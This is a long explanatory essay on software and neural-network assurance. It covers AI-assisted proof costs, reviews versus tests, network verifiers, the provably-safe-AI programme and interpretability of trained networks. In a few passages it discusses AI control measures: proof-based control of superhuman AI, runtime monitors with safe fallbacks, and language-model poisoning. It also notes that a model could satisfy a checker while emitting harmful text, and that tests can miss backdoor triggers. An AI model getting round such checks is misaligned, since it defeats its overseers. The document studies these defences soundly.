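It is also unclear how much money AI saves. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) multiplies one proof system's average cost of $12.60 per problem by seL4's 70,000 to 140,000 proof goals, which gives $0.9 million to $1.8 million. The part of the original proof that was specific to seL4 took 11 person-years, or $2.2 million if a person-year costs $200,000. On these figures, AI would save about $0.4 million to $1.3 million. The estimate is rough because many of seL4's goals may be easier than the benchmark problems, and because prices are falling.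 *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) reports a method that costs up to 30.9 per cent less than its strongest competitor.

None of these figures includes the work of deciding what to prove. In the Iris experiment, people had already found true, useful lemmas and arranged them so that each one followed from the others. The seL4 team spent about 80 per cent of the first stage of its proof on invariants, and some of the invariants it tried to prove turned out to be false. A model that can prove a given statement may need much longer to find the right statement to prove.

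Even if a model could do all of this, people would still have to choose the specification. A proof checker can check whether a proof establishes a statement, but not whether the statement captures what people wanted. Kan and colleagues had to reject any attempt in which the model had changed or dropped a lemma, because a valid proof of an easier statement would otherwise have passed. The lift specification has the same weakness, since a lift that never moves satisfies the requirement that no current reaches the motor while the door switch is open. A model could suggest adding that the lift must answer calls, but somebody still has to decide how long passengers may wait and what should happen in a fire. The verification company Galois says in *Formal methods + AI* that the specification is perhaps the hardest part of verifying trained networks.

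If proofs took less work, they could at least help people check their specifications. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables parts of a program at random and tries to verify what is left. If the proof still succeeds, the specification doesn't require the missing part, and an engineer can ask whether it should. People wrote the proofs for systems like seL4 by hand. Repeating such a proof for thousands of altered versions would once have taken far too much work, but AI might make it practical. This method would still miss a requirement that both the program and the specification leave out, such as what the lift should do if the door switch sticks.

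## Do reviews find defects that tests miss?

Reviewers have found defects in many kinds of systems, from Skylab's sneak circuits to the wrongly connected clocks that DIALOG reported. But these findings don't show that testers would have missed the defects. To find out, someone has to review and test the same system, then compare the two lists of defects.

### What a second method adds

Suppose a program contains 100 defects. Tests find 60 and a review finds 50, and 30 defects appear on both lists. Together, the two methods find

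60 + 50 − 30 = 80.

The number of defects a review adds depends on how many of its findings the tests also caught. If a design has 100 defects, and tests find 60 while a review finds 50, with 30 found by both, the review adds 20, which is half of what the tests missed. If the tests had caught all 50 of the review's findings, the review would have added nothing. If they had caught only 10, it would have added 40, and the two methods together would have found all 100.

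A review that finds few defects can add more than one that finds many, if the tests missed most of what it found. A review that finds only 25 defects still adds 20 if the tests found five of them. The choice also depends on what else the money could buy. If a second team of testers would add 10 defects to the first team's list, a review that costs the same has to add more than 10 to be the better choice.

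The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many defects exist. The review found 30, or half, of the 60 defects that the tests found. If the two methods find defects independently, the review probably found half of all the defects too, so its 50 findings suggest a total of 100. In general, the estimate is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap. It is too low when some defects are easy for both methods to find. With an overlap of 45, for example, the estimate would be 67 even if there were really 100 defects. The estimate is too high when the two methods tend to find different kinds of defects.

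### Fagan's inspections

The best-known figures for human review come from IBM. Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976) describes a meeting of about four people: a moderator from another project, the designer, the programmer and a tester. They study the design beforehand, along with a checklist of common errors. One of them, usually the programmer, then explains the design in his own words, covering every piece of logic and every branch at least once. The others look for errors but don't discuss how to fix them. Sessions last at most two hours, because teams find fewer errors after that.

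The insurance company Aetna inspected the design and code of a program of 4,439 statements. The inspections found 38 errors per 1,000 statements, and the programmers' later tests found another 8 per 1,000. Acceptance testing and six months of use revealed no more, so the inspections had found 82 per cent of the known errors.

We can learn little from this figure about which errors tests would have missed, because the inspectors went first and the testers could find only what was left. Tests might have caught 35 of the 38 errors, or only 10. The 8 errors found later do show that a careful inspection can miss errors that tests find.

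In another comparison, an inspected part of an IBM operating system had 38 per cent fewer errors in later testing than a part reviewed by walk-through, a less formal method. This is evidence for careful review, but the comparison included no unreviewed part. Fagan estimated that inspecting the design saved 94 hours of programmers' time per 1,000 lines and inspecting the code saved 51, while inspecting the results of the first tests took 20 hours more than it saved. He warned that these results depended on many factors and did not represent every situation.

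### Reading against testing

Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, avoided the problem of who goes first. They gave 42 students and 32 professional programmers short programs that contained known faults. Each person used three methods, each on a different program:

- In code reading, they worked out what each small piece of the program did, combined these into a description of the whole, and compared it with the specification.
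- In functional testing, they chose inputs from the specification without seeing the code.
- In structural testing, they chose inputs that would make every statement run at least once.

The four programs were 145 to 365 lines long and contained 34 faults in all. The original programmers had made some by mistake, and the experimenters had added others.

The professionals found an average of 5.1 faults per program by reading, 4.5 by functional testing and 3.3 by structural testing. Reading also found faults faster, at 3.3 an hour against 1.8 for either kind of testing. This surprised the professionals, who had mostly used functional testing and believed it worked best. Among the students, reading had no clear advantage over functional testing. *A comparison of software verification techniques* (1985), a NASA report, also concludes that reading finds the most errors at the lowest cost, but it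 appears to describe the same professionals, so it isn't independent confirmation.

The methods differed in the kinds of fault they found. These are the average percentages for everyone who took part:

| Kind of fault | Code reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something left out | 56 | 61 | 39 |
| Wrong path through the program | 43 | 67 | 49 |
| Wrong assumption about another part | 47 | 31 | 25 |
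| Wrong calculation | 71 | 64 | 59 |
| All faults | 54 | 55 | 41 |

Code readers did best at finding defects caused by wrong assumptions about other parts of a program. One program that stored book references used the key "ZZZ" to mark the end of its input. If a real reference had that key, the program ignored it and every reference after it. There are 17,576 possible three-letter keys, so a tester who picks keys at random is unlikely to try this one, but a reader can see the special case in the code. Functional testers did best at finding defects that made a program take the wrong path, such as adding a record when the user had asked to replace one that didn't exist.

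Almost half of the structural testers found none of the omissions in their program. That makes sense, because running every line of a program doesn't reveal that a line is missing. Testers ran 97 per cent of the statements on average, but those who ran more did not find more faults.

Testers also overlooked failures in the output. Their inputs made 68 per cent of the faults visible there, but they noticed only 70 per cent of these, so about one fault in five was visible but missed. Better inputs would not have helped with those, but checking the output more carefully might have.

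Basili and Selby's comparison has limits. The programs were tiny, and they had no comments, which made them harder to read than usual. The comparison also reports only averages, so we can't tell how many of the same faults readers and testers found. The different strengths in the table suggest that the overlap was not close to complete.

### Why the replications disagree

Later experiments did not settle which method finds more defects. Roper, Wood and Miller repeated the comparison with 47 students in *An Empirical Evaluation of Defect Detection Techniques* and found the three techniques broadly similar in effectiveness. Runeson and Andrews compared inspection with unit testing, in which programmers test small parts of a program separately. The testers detected significantly more defects but took longer, and the difference in defects per hour was not significant. Inspectors more often identified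 the cause of what they found, which matters because a tester who sees a wrong answer still has to find the mistake behind it.

Juristo, Vegas and colleagues (2012) report the result least favourable to reading in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading*. They ran the experiment eight times, with 455 students in total, and included reading in six of the runs. Two kinds of testing, similar to Basili and Selby's, caught 79 and 78 per cent of the faults on average, while reading caught 47 per cent.

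However, the scoring favoured the testers. Students who used a testing method got credit for writing a test that would reveal the fault, whether or not they noticed the failure, while readers had to report the fault. If Juristo's testers had noticed only 70 per cent of visible failures, as Basili and Selby's did, their score would have fallen from 79 to about 56 per cent, and their lead over readers from 32 points to 9. This adjustment is rough because the two studies used different people and programs, but much of the gap may come from the scoring.

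How well reading works may also depend on who does the reading and what they read. Juristo's students did only slightly worse at reading than at testing on one program, but much worse on the other two. Juristo and colleagues could find nothing special about that program. Faults they had classified as the same type were also easy to find in one program and hard to find in another. With this much variation, a single percentage for how well reading works isn't very informative.

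The experiments agree more closely on whether reviews and tests find the same defects. Runeson and Andrews found that inspectors and testers detected different defects. *What do we know about defect detection methods* (2006), a survey of ten experiments and two case studies, calls the results somewhat inconclusive but says that different methods find different types of defect. It recommends inspection for requirements and designs, and testing for code. Requirements and designs often can't be run, so they can't yet be tested.

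Different people using the same method find different faults. In Juristo's experiment, each fault was found by at least some students, and the researchers suggested that several people apply the same testing technique. So if a reviewer finds defects that a tester missed, part of the reason may be that a second person looked.

### Automatic tools and their false alarms

A program can also review code. *Comparing Bug Finding Tools with Reviews and Tests* (Wagner, Jürjens and colleagues, 2017) describes a study from about 2005 of five web applications, four of them from the phone company O2 Germany. The researchers ran three tools that search Java code for suspicious patterns and, separately, several hundred tests. Experienced developers helped check every warning. Three programmers also reviewed the smallest of the O2 applications, which had about 3,000 lines.

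The tools and the tests found none of the same defects. The tools found, for example, database connections that the program opened but never closed. Such a program works normally in an ordinary test and fails only when many people use it at once and the connections run out. The tests found mistakes in the program's logic, such as deletions that left some data behind. A tool that looks for patterns can't detect an incomplete deletion because it has no information about what should be deleted.

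The review found 26 defects that could crash the program or produce a wrong result, the tests found 25, and the tools found 12. The tools found the most defects overall, with 585 against 152 for the review and 32 for the tests, but most of their findings were untidy code, such as unused variables.

The review found 26 defects in one small program, which is impressive given that the reviewers had not prepared. However, 12 of the 26 were repeats of one mistake, and Wagner and colleagues had tested that program less thoroughly than the others. It is also unclear how many defects the review and the tests both found, because a "wrong result" on one list might be a "logical error" on the other.

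About 66 per cent of the tools' warnings were false alarms, but the rate differed greatly between minor and serious warnings. All 525 warnings about untidy code were correct. Only 97 of the 1,343 warnings about crashes, wrong results or poor error handling were correct, a false alarm rate of 93 per cent. About half of these serious warnings came from one tool, which flagged ignored return values 693 times and was correct four times. Without those 693 warnings, 86 per cent of the serious warnings were still false alarms.

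A high share of false alarms would be hard to avoid even with a better tool, because serious defects are rare. Suppose that 10 of a program's 1,000 functions contain a serious defect, and a tool flags 90 per cent of the bad functions and 5 per cent of the good ones. It reports 9 real defects and about 50 false alarms, so 85 per cent of its warnings are wrong. An engineer who has just read 20 false alarms may not read the next warning carefully.

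### Why lists of known bugs mislead

Researchers often test tools by running them on old versions of code and checking whether they warn about real bugs that programmers have since fixed. The scores are low. *How Often Do Single-Statement Bugs Occur?* (2019) reports that SpotBugs, the successor to one of Wagner's tools, located about 12 per cent of bugs that involved a single statement. It counted any warning on the right line as a success, even if the warning was about something else. With every type of warning switched on, SpotBugs also reported more than 200 million other possible bugs. Habib and Pradel (2018) found that three tools would have caught only 4.5 per cent of the known bugs in their study.

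These scores probably understate what the tools can do, for two reasons. One is that the collections contain only bugs that survived earlier checks. Suppose a program starts with 100 bugs, and a tool could find 43 of them. If the programmers use a similar tool as they write the code and fix 40 of those 43, 60 bugs remain for the collection, and the tool can find only three of them. Its score is 5 per cent, although it could have found 43 per cent of the original bugs.

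The other reason is that researchers need to reproduce the bugs. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) describes a widely used collection, Defects4J, which contains 357 reproducible bugs from five Java projects. This requirement favours bugs that a test can reveal. An unclosed database connection that causes trouble only under heavy use is less likely to be included, though reviews are most useful for this sort of defect. Researchers can use a collection like this to see what a tool misses, but not what it would add to testing.

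It can't measure false alarms either. A warning that matches no known bug might be wrong, or it might point to an unreported bug. Someone has to check each warning, as Wagner and colleagues did.

Artificial bugs planted to evaluate bug-finding tools may be easier to find than real ones. *Automatic Static Bug Detection for Machine Learning Libraries* (2023) describes a study that compared the two, using public records of security flaws in 27 projects. The tools did well on the artificial bugs but missed a high percentage of the real ones.

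*An Empirical Study on Bug Severity Estimation using Source Code Metrics* (2022) found that SpotBugs often assigned the wrong severity to the bugs it detected. In the Defects4J dataset, it labelled 20 high-severity bugs and two critical ones as low severity. An engineer who read only the most serious warnings to avoid false alarms would have missed all 22.

### Language models as reviewers

The comparisons above involved people or pattern-matching tools. A language model can read both a requirement and the code, so it could in principle detect that a deletion leaves data behind. The language model in CircuitLM does a similar job for circuit diagrams.

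However, a model said to have "reviewed" a program may only have read the code and listed what looked wrong, which is static review. Or it may have worked as an agent that also ran the program, wrote a test for each suspected defect, and reported only those whose tests failed, which is partly dynamic testing. Such an agent should raise fewer false alarms, because a failed test is good evidence of a defect. But it may also discard real defects that are hard to trigger, such as the unclosed connections, so we could learn little from its score about what reading alone can find.

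Old bug collections are a poor test of either kind of model. Defects4J has been public since at least 2015, so a model may have been trained on both the bugs and their fixes. To compare a model's false alarms with those of older tools, researchers would need to check its warnings on unpublished code and report the results for serious defects separately, since correct warnings about unused variables could be enough to make an overall rate look good.

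### What would settle the question

It seems fairly clear that reviews of ordinary software find some defects that tests miss. Researchers who compared the defects found by each method saw differences, and some of these, such as connections that fail only under load, have good explanations. It is much less clear how many additional serious defects a review finds, or whether it finds more than extra testing would. In Wagner's study, pattern-searching tools found few additional serious defects and raised many false alarms. Evidence about large systems is also limited, because most of the controlled experiments used programs of a few hundred lines.

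A better experiment would start with several large programs that nobody had yet reviewed or tested. Two teams would test each program separately and a third would review it without running it, all with the same number of hours, including time spent on false alarms. Researchers could add a fourth team that used a language model only to read the code, and a fifth that let the model run it. Judges who didn't know which team had made a report would decide whether the defect was real, how serious it was, and whether another team had found it too. The researchers would follow the programs in use for a few years to see which defects every team had missed.

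The important comparison would be between the second team of testers and the reviewers. If the second team added 10 serious defects to the first team's list and the reviewers added 20, the case for review would be strong, even if the reviewers found fewer defects in total. If both added 10, the benefit would probably come from having more people look, and a company could spend the money on either.

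## Can proofs be extended to neural networks?

In the experiments that compared reviews with tests, every method missed some faults. A proof would rule out a whole class of faults. A neural network looks like a good candidate for proof because it is a fixed sequence of additions, multiplications and simple functions.

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove such statements. It starts with a trained network f, a set of inputs D and a set of acceptable outputs S, and it has to show that

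for every x in D, f(x) is in S.

To prove the property, the verifier must show that no input in D yields a forbidden output. If it instead finds an input that does, anyone can check this counterexample by running the network once.

Most research concerns one property, local robustness. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, define it as the requirement that

if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then f(x′) = f(x).

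Here x is one input, such as a photograph of a dog, and x′ is any input close to it. In the usual version, no number in x may change by more than ε. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If each number can rise by one brightness step, fall by one or stay the same, a single proof covers about 10^1466 altered pictures.

Researchers like robustness partly because proving it doesn't require a definition of a dog. But the proof applies only to the neighbourhood of one picture, so another photograph of the same dog needs a new proof. The proof also doesn't show that the original answer was right, since a network that calls every picture a dog is perfectly robust.

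### A small network, proved in two ways

Take a network with two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1:

f(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a).

Suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Interval analysis puts both a − b and b − a between −1 and 1, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 1 and their sum between 0 and 2. This bound is too loose to prove the property because interval analysis treats the two ReLUs as independent, when in fact they can never both be positive.

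The verifier can recover it by splitting the problem on the sign of a − b:

- If a ≥ b, the second ReLU is 0 and the output is a − b, which is at most 1.
- If a < b, the first ReLU is 0 and the output is b − a, which is also at most 1.

These two cases cover every input, so the property holds.

A better bound makes the split unnecessary. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Therefore

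f(a, b) ≤ (a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel because the lines express each unit's bounds in terms of a and b. The best current verifiers use linear bounds of this kind and split the problem only when the bounds are too loose.

These bounds can easily become too loose. If we add two more units to the sum, ReLU(a + b − 1) and ReLU(1 − a − b), the straight lines bound this second pair by 1 as well. The total bound is then 2, but the true maximum is still 1. To prove that, the verifier has to split on the signs of both a − b and a + b − 1, which makes four cases. For example, if both are positive, the output is (a − b) + (a + b − 1) = 2a − 1, which is at most 1.

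### Why the cases multiply

Each unit whose input sign the bounds leave undecided can double the number of cases, so n such units may require 2^n cases. In a well-known set of test networks used for aircraft collision avoidance, each network has 300 units. If every sign were undecided, there would be about 2 × 10^90 cases.

In practice, many signs are settled in advance. If a unit's input is positive for every x in D, the verifier doesn't have to consider the negative case. A smaller D settles more signs, which is one reason verifiers work best on tiny changes to a picture. The difficulty also depends on how the network is written. In a report on the annual competition for these tools, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network to compute the same function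 with more unsettled signs, which makes the same property harder to prove.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no ordering of the cases is likely to remove the problem altogether. Nobody has found a method that is always fast for any of the many NP-complete problems, and finding one would give a fast method for all of them.

A verifier that was fast on every network could also quickly solve every logic puzzle of the following kind, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. The puzzle is to make each of several statements true or false so that a list of conditions, such as "p or q or not r", all hold. It can be turned into a network with one input for each statement, 0 for false and 1 for true, and one unit for each condition. The example condition fails only when p and q are 0 and r is 1, and the unit ReLU(r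 − p − q) returns 1 in that case and 0 in the other seven. The puzzle therefore has a solution exactly when some combination of 0s and 1s makes all of these units return 0. A few extra units can rule out input values between 0 and 1.

The theorem covers the worst case, in which a network encodes a logic puzzle. Networks in practical use aren't trained to do that, so the theorem doesn't show how well verifiers work on them.

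### What verifiers could do in 2026

The neural network verification competition VNN-COMP ranked 13 tools in 2026, up from seven in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94 per cent), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182 others.

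This is a strong result, but it depends on the choice of problems. Almost a third of them involved sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 weights. The organisers also entered a deliberately simple tool that searches for a counterexample and tries linear bounds, but never splits a problem into subproblems. It settled 46 per cent of the problems.

The networks varied enormously in size:

| Task | Weights | Numbers in the input |
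|---|---|---|
| Advising aircraft on collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| Classifying small pictures with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Classifying pictures into 200 categories | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| Generating road scenes | 500,000–68 million | 5 |
| Classifying large photographs | 138 million | about 150,000 |

These are the sizes of the networks entered, and a large network may come with a property that is easy to verify. For the network with 138 million weights, some of the properties allow only a single pixel to change. The network that generates road scenes has five inputs, so a verifier can divide the input range into small pieces instead of splitting on millions of signs.

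Other published figures for the largest network a verifier can handle appear to conflict. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) says that going beyond a few million neurons remains a challenge. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) says that the verifier Marabou can handle 68 million nodes, citing the 2024 competition report, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024). Although "node" normally means neuron, the 68 million probably counts weights, because the largest road-scene network in the 2026 competition has that many weights. A layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 neurons has a million weights, so a limit of a few million neurons is compatible with 68 million weights.

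Developers can make verification easier by training a network with it in mind, though the results are still modest. Ladner and colleagues report that one network, which sorts small pictures into ten categories, labels 84 per cent of them correctly. For 66 per cent of the pictures, α,β-CROWN can also prove that changing each number in the picture by up to two brightness steps cannot alter the label. For a similar network trained to withstand eight steps, these figures fall to 57 and 35 per cent.

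Language models are much further from being verifiable. They are transformers, which use more complicated functions than ReLU. Designers cut the competition's picture-classifying transformers down to two or three layers to make them verifiable at all, and these networks label only about 60 per cent of pictures correctly. The smallest language model in the poisoning experiments of Souly and colleagues had 600 million weights, about 8,000 times as many as these networks have.

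### Whether to believe the verifier

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, but in 2026 even α,β-CROWN had one result that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The fourth-place tool had 94 such results. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

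A clean record is limited evidence that a verifier is correct, because nobody knows the right answer to most of the problems. If every tool makes the same mistake, the organisers won't notice. They therefore include some problems with counterexamples that are deliberately hard to find, and others made from logic puzzles with known answers. In the longer term, they want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check, as theorem provers do.

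Even a correct proof may describe a slightly different network from the one that runs. Most verifiers reason about exact numbers, while computers round after each step. Manino and colleagues give the example of the function x / (|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of ReLU. In exact arithmetic, a larger x never gives a smaller result. In 32-bit arithmetic, the result falls from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994 when x rises from 15 to 15.000003. Rounding errors like this can accumulate over many layers and are large enough to invalidate many existing safety proofs.

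One remedy is to verify the code that carries out the network's calculations, including the rounding. Manino and colleagues tried eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of such code, the largest with 170,000 weights. On average, the verifiers gave the right answer in 11 per cent of cases, the wrong answer in 3 per cent, and no answer in the rest.

### Nobody has a formula for "harmless"

Faster verifiers would not help with a property that nobody can write down. For a collision-avoidance network, the inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can define a dangerous situation and the advice that would be wrong in it. A language model's inputs and outputs are text. Whether an answer is honest depends on facts outside the text, and whether it is harmless depends on who reads it and what they do next, since a paragraph about drug doses may help a nurse and endanger someone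 else.

The sentence classifiers in the competition show how far researchers can currently get. One of them recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, because European law requires chatbots to disclose this. The researchers built each specification in four steps:

1. They took a sentence such as "Are you a robot?" and produced many variants by changing letters and words and by asking a language model to rephrase it.
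2. A separate network turned each variant into a list of 30 numbers.
3. They found the smallest box, in the space of these lists, that contained all the variants.
4. They asked the verifier to prove that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box.

The box covers infinitely many points, but nobody has proved that the next user's wording will fall inside it. The box may also contain points that correspond to sentences with a different meaning, or to no sentence. The proof covers only the small classifier, not the network that produces the 30 numbers or whether the chatbot then tells the truth.

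Developers could instead train a second network to recognise harmful text and define "harmless" as whatever that network accepts. This gives a formula, and newer specification languages can express properties that involve several networks. Alberti and colleagues, for instance, show how to state that two networks never differ by more than a fixed amount. But the proof would only be as reliable as the second network, because a language model could satisfy the specification while producing harmful text that the second network fails to recognise.

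### A drug-dosing controller

Proofs have worked better when the property is a physical limit. Sirman and colleagues trained a small network to choose doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if too much builds up in the blood. The network's five inputs are the drug's concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. They wanted to prove that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however long the treatment lasts.

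A neural network verifier can't prove this directly, because it reasons about one forward pass at a time. Sirman and colleagues therefore looked for a property of a single dose that would be enough. Let c be the current concentration, f(c) the dose the network chooses, and p the peak rise that each unit of the drug causes in this patient. The property is

c + p f(c) ≤ the safe limit.

Suppose the limit is 40, the current concentration is 30, and each unit of the drug adds at most 0.5. The network may then give at most 20 units.

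The rest of the proof concerns the timing of doses. The doses are far enough apart that each one passes its peak before the next. When a new dose is due, the drug from earlier doses is therefore already declining and can contribute at most c from then on. The new dose adds at most p f(c), so the total stays within the limit until the following dose, when the same reasoning applies. Marabou proved the property of the network, and Rocq, the theorem prover formerly called Coq, checked the timing argument.

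This guarantee covers a neural network for an unlimited period, which no amount of testing could give, but it applies to a simplified patient. The model treats the body as a single container and assumes that the patient swallows the drug, whereas hospitals normally give vancomycin for severe infections through a vein. The training data came from 50 simulated patients. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well the network treats infections, and a network that gave almost no drug would also satisfy the safety property. Rocq accepts Marabou's result without checking it, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the proof.

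The theorem as they state it also has a gap. The total concentration includes only the controller's own doses, not any drug already in the blood when treatment began. The first dose allows for that drug, but the formula for later doses leaves it out. The gap looks easy to repair, because leftover drug also declines over time and a real controller would measure it. But Marabou and Rocq could not have detected it, because the statement they helped to prove is true.

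### The programme for provably safe AI

Some researchers want guarantees of this kind for much more capable systems. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro argued that mathematical proof is the only reliable way to control an AI that is more capable than people. They proposed using AI to do most of the work, including converting what a network has learned into ordinary code that is easier to verify.

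Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues made the proposal more specific in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They ask for a world model that describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may bound the probability of harm rather than rule harm out. The dosing controller has all three parts on a small scale. Its world model is the equation for the drug in the blood, and its specification is the safe limit.

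The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency took up the idea in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme led by Dalrymple. The programme planned to focus on particular uses, such as balancing an electricity grid, for which engineers already have good models and can define failure.

Critics doubt that anyone can build the world model for more open-ended uses. Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, and that nobody can model people, living cells or whole societies accurately enough for the proof to apply to them. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, someone would need a model that predicts its effects on the human body.

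Supporters reply that a world model can be useful without being complete. It can include a margin for what its makers don't know, and a monitor can switch the AI to a safe fallback when events differ from the model's predictions. This is a good answer for a power grid, where instruments quickly show a problem and engineers know how to shut equipment down, but a weaker one for a chatbot's advice, where the harm may appear months later and nobody is measuring it.

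A more modest approach is to verify only a small part of the system that every action must pass through. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, connect a large model, which interprets images and instructions, to a small network with two layers of 32 units. The small network also receives readings such as the distances to nearby obstacles, and it alone chooses the robot's next move. The verifier checks the small network for every message the large model could send, so the result holds even if the large model's interpretation of the scene is completely wrong. seL4's proof deals with untrusted programs in much the same way.

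The verifier certifies regions of the small network's inputs. Outside those regions, a separate program checks each move and replaces unsafe ones. This combination produced no safety violations in Corsi and colleagues' experiments. But their guarantee is statistical, meaning that with a chosen level of confidence, at most a small fraction of the certified region is unsafe. A robot that spent most of its time in that fraction could still fail often. The method also needs a safety rule that can be defined by sensor readings. This works for collisions, which a distance sensor can detect in advance, but no comparable sensor detects misleading answers.

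### Do impossibility theorems settle the matter?

Several papers argue that proving AI safe is impossible in principle. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses Rice's theorem to show that no method can decide, for every possible AI, whether its outputs meet a given standard. But it recommends building systems from parts already proved safe, instead of trying to verify an arbitrary system afterwards.

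As with ordinary software, the theorem doesn't apply to a system with limited memory. For a ReLU network of fixed size, splitting into cases by the sign of each ReLU's input will eventually settle any property that linear inequalities can express. Recurrent networks read a sequence of any length one item at a time, and Bollig shows that no algorithm can decide, for every such network, whether it accepts at least one sequence. But that result assumes numbers of unlimited precision, which no real computer can store. For networks that people run in practice, the obstacle is again the number of cases.

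Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, makes a different argument, which he says holds regardless of computing power. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string of symbols x is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, but a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity because the program has to contain nearly all of them.

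Hasan represents one use of an AI system as a string x, which records the input, the output and the policy that the output should follow. He then proves that, for any sound system of proof and any sufficiently large n, no proof exists of the statement

x complies with the policy, and K(x) > n.

Suppose we could prove that K(x) > n for some x. We could then write a program that goes through all possible proofs, stops at the first one that proves K(x) > n for some x, and prints that x. The program only needs to contain the rules of the proof system and the number n, so for large n it is much shorter than n. This contradicts K(x) > n, because a program shorter than n prints x.

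This is correct, and it is essentially Chaitin's 1974 theorem with a clause about policy added. But it does not support Hasan's conclusion that no verifier can certify all compliant cases above a certain complexity. Although nobody can prove the combined statement that x is compliant and highly complex, it may still be easy to prove that x is compliant.

For example, suppose the policy is that the first digit of x must be 0. Half of all binary strings comply, including many of very high complexity, which is enough to satisfy Hasan's assumptions. Yet anyone can prove that a string complies by looking at its first digit. The same is true of any policy a program can check for a given input and output, since running the check is a proof. No proof system can settle every case of some properties, such as whether an arbitrary program will run forever, but the reason is not that the strings involved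 are complex.

Hasan recommends that AI systems attach a proof of compliance to each output, so that nobody needs a universal verifier. This could be useful, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. But his theorem is not a reason to prefer this approach. An attached proof must still be valid in some proof system, and if that system contains no proof that an output is compliant, the AI has nothing to attach.

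## Can the structure of a trained network be understood?

A verifier can prove properties of a network that nobody understands, but only if the network is small or the property is simple. If a trained network had parts with recognisable functions, as a lift's wiring does, a reviewer could check the parts and then their connections. People disagree about whether trained networks have such parts.

Boiten, a professor of cyber security who spent his first 20 years of research on formal methods, gives the sceptics' case in an article for BCS, the British professional body for computing. He argues that engineers manage complicated systems through compositionality: they understand a whole system from the meanings of its parts and how they fit together, so they can verify a component once and rely on it afterwards. In his view, current neural networks have no internal structure that relates meaningfully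 to what they do, so engineers can't test one piece separately. They also can't say how much of the network a set of tests has covered, because every computation involves all of it. Retraining the network to fix one error may cause others. Boiten concludes that engineers can verify such a network only by testing it as a whole, which is never enough, though he says he would be happy to be proved wrong.

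Interpretability researchers reply that networks do contain parts with functions. They call these parts circuits, which are small sets of units and connections that together perform one task. They agree that circuits are hard to see in an ordinary network, where one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network handles more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. If this explanation is right, the structure exists, but researchers have to separate the overlapping concepts to see it.

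Researchers look for circuits in two ways. They can trace connections through the weights, which is static review, or they can run the network on examples, record its activations, and switch off one unit at a time to see what changes. The second method is dynamic testing, so if none of the examples contains a backdoor's trigger, a unit that matters only when the trigger is present will seem to do nothing.

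### Tracing weights by hand

*AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny trained networks from the Alignment Research Center, a research group that works on the theory of AI alignment. Some of the networks find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For a list of two numbers, this is the position of the smaller one, and the network has two neurons and 10 weights.

The researchers also built a version by hand, which is easy to follow. The network reads the first number, x, and its two neurons take the values ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The first value minus the second is always x. When the network reads the second number, y, its weights combine y with that difference, and the neurons become

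A = ReLU(y − x) and B = ReLU(x − y).

The score for the first position is A − B, which equals y − x, and the score for the second position is B − A, which equals x − y. The network chooses the position with the higher score. For the numbers 3 and 5, A is 2 and B is 0, so the first position scores 2, the second scores −2, and the network chooses the first. The same algebra shows that the network is right for every pair of different numbers.

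The trained network's weights have the same pattern of signs but slightly different sizes. For some inputs, it multiplies x and y by two numbers that should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048, then compares the results. From this mismatch, the researchers calculated that the network should be wrong about once in 13,000 pairs, which is very close to the measured rate. Learning this from testing alone would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

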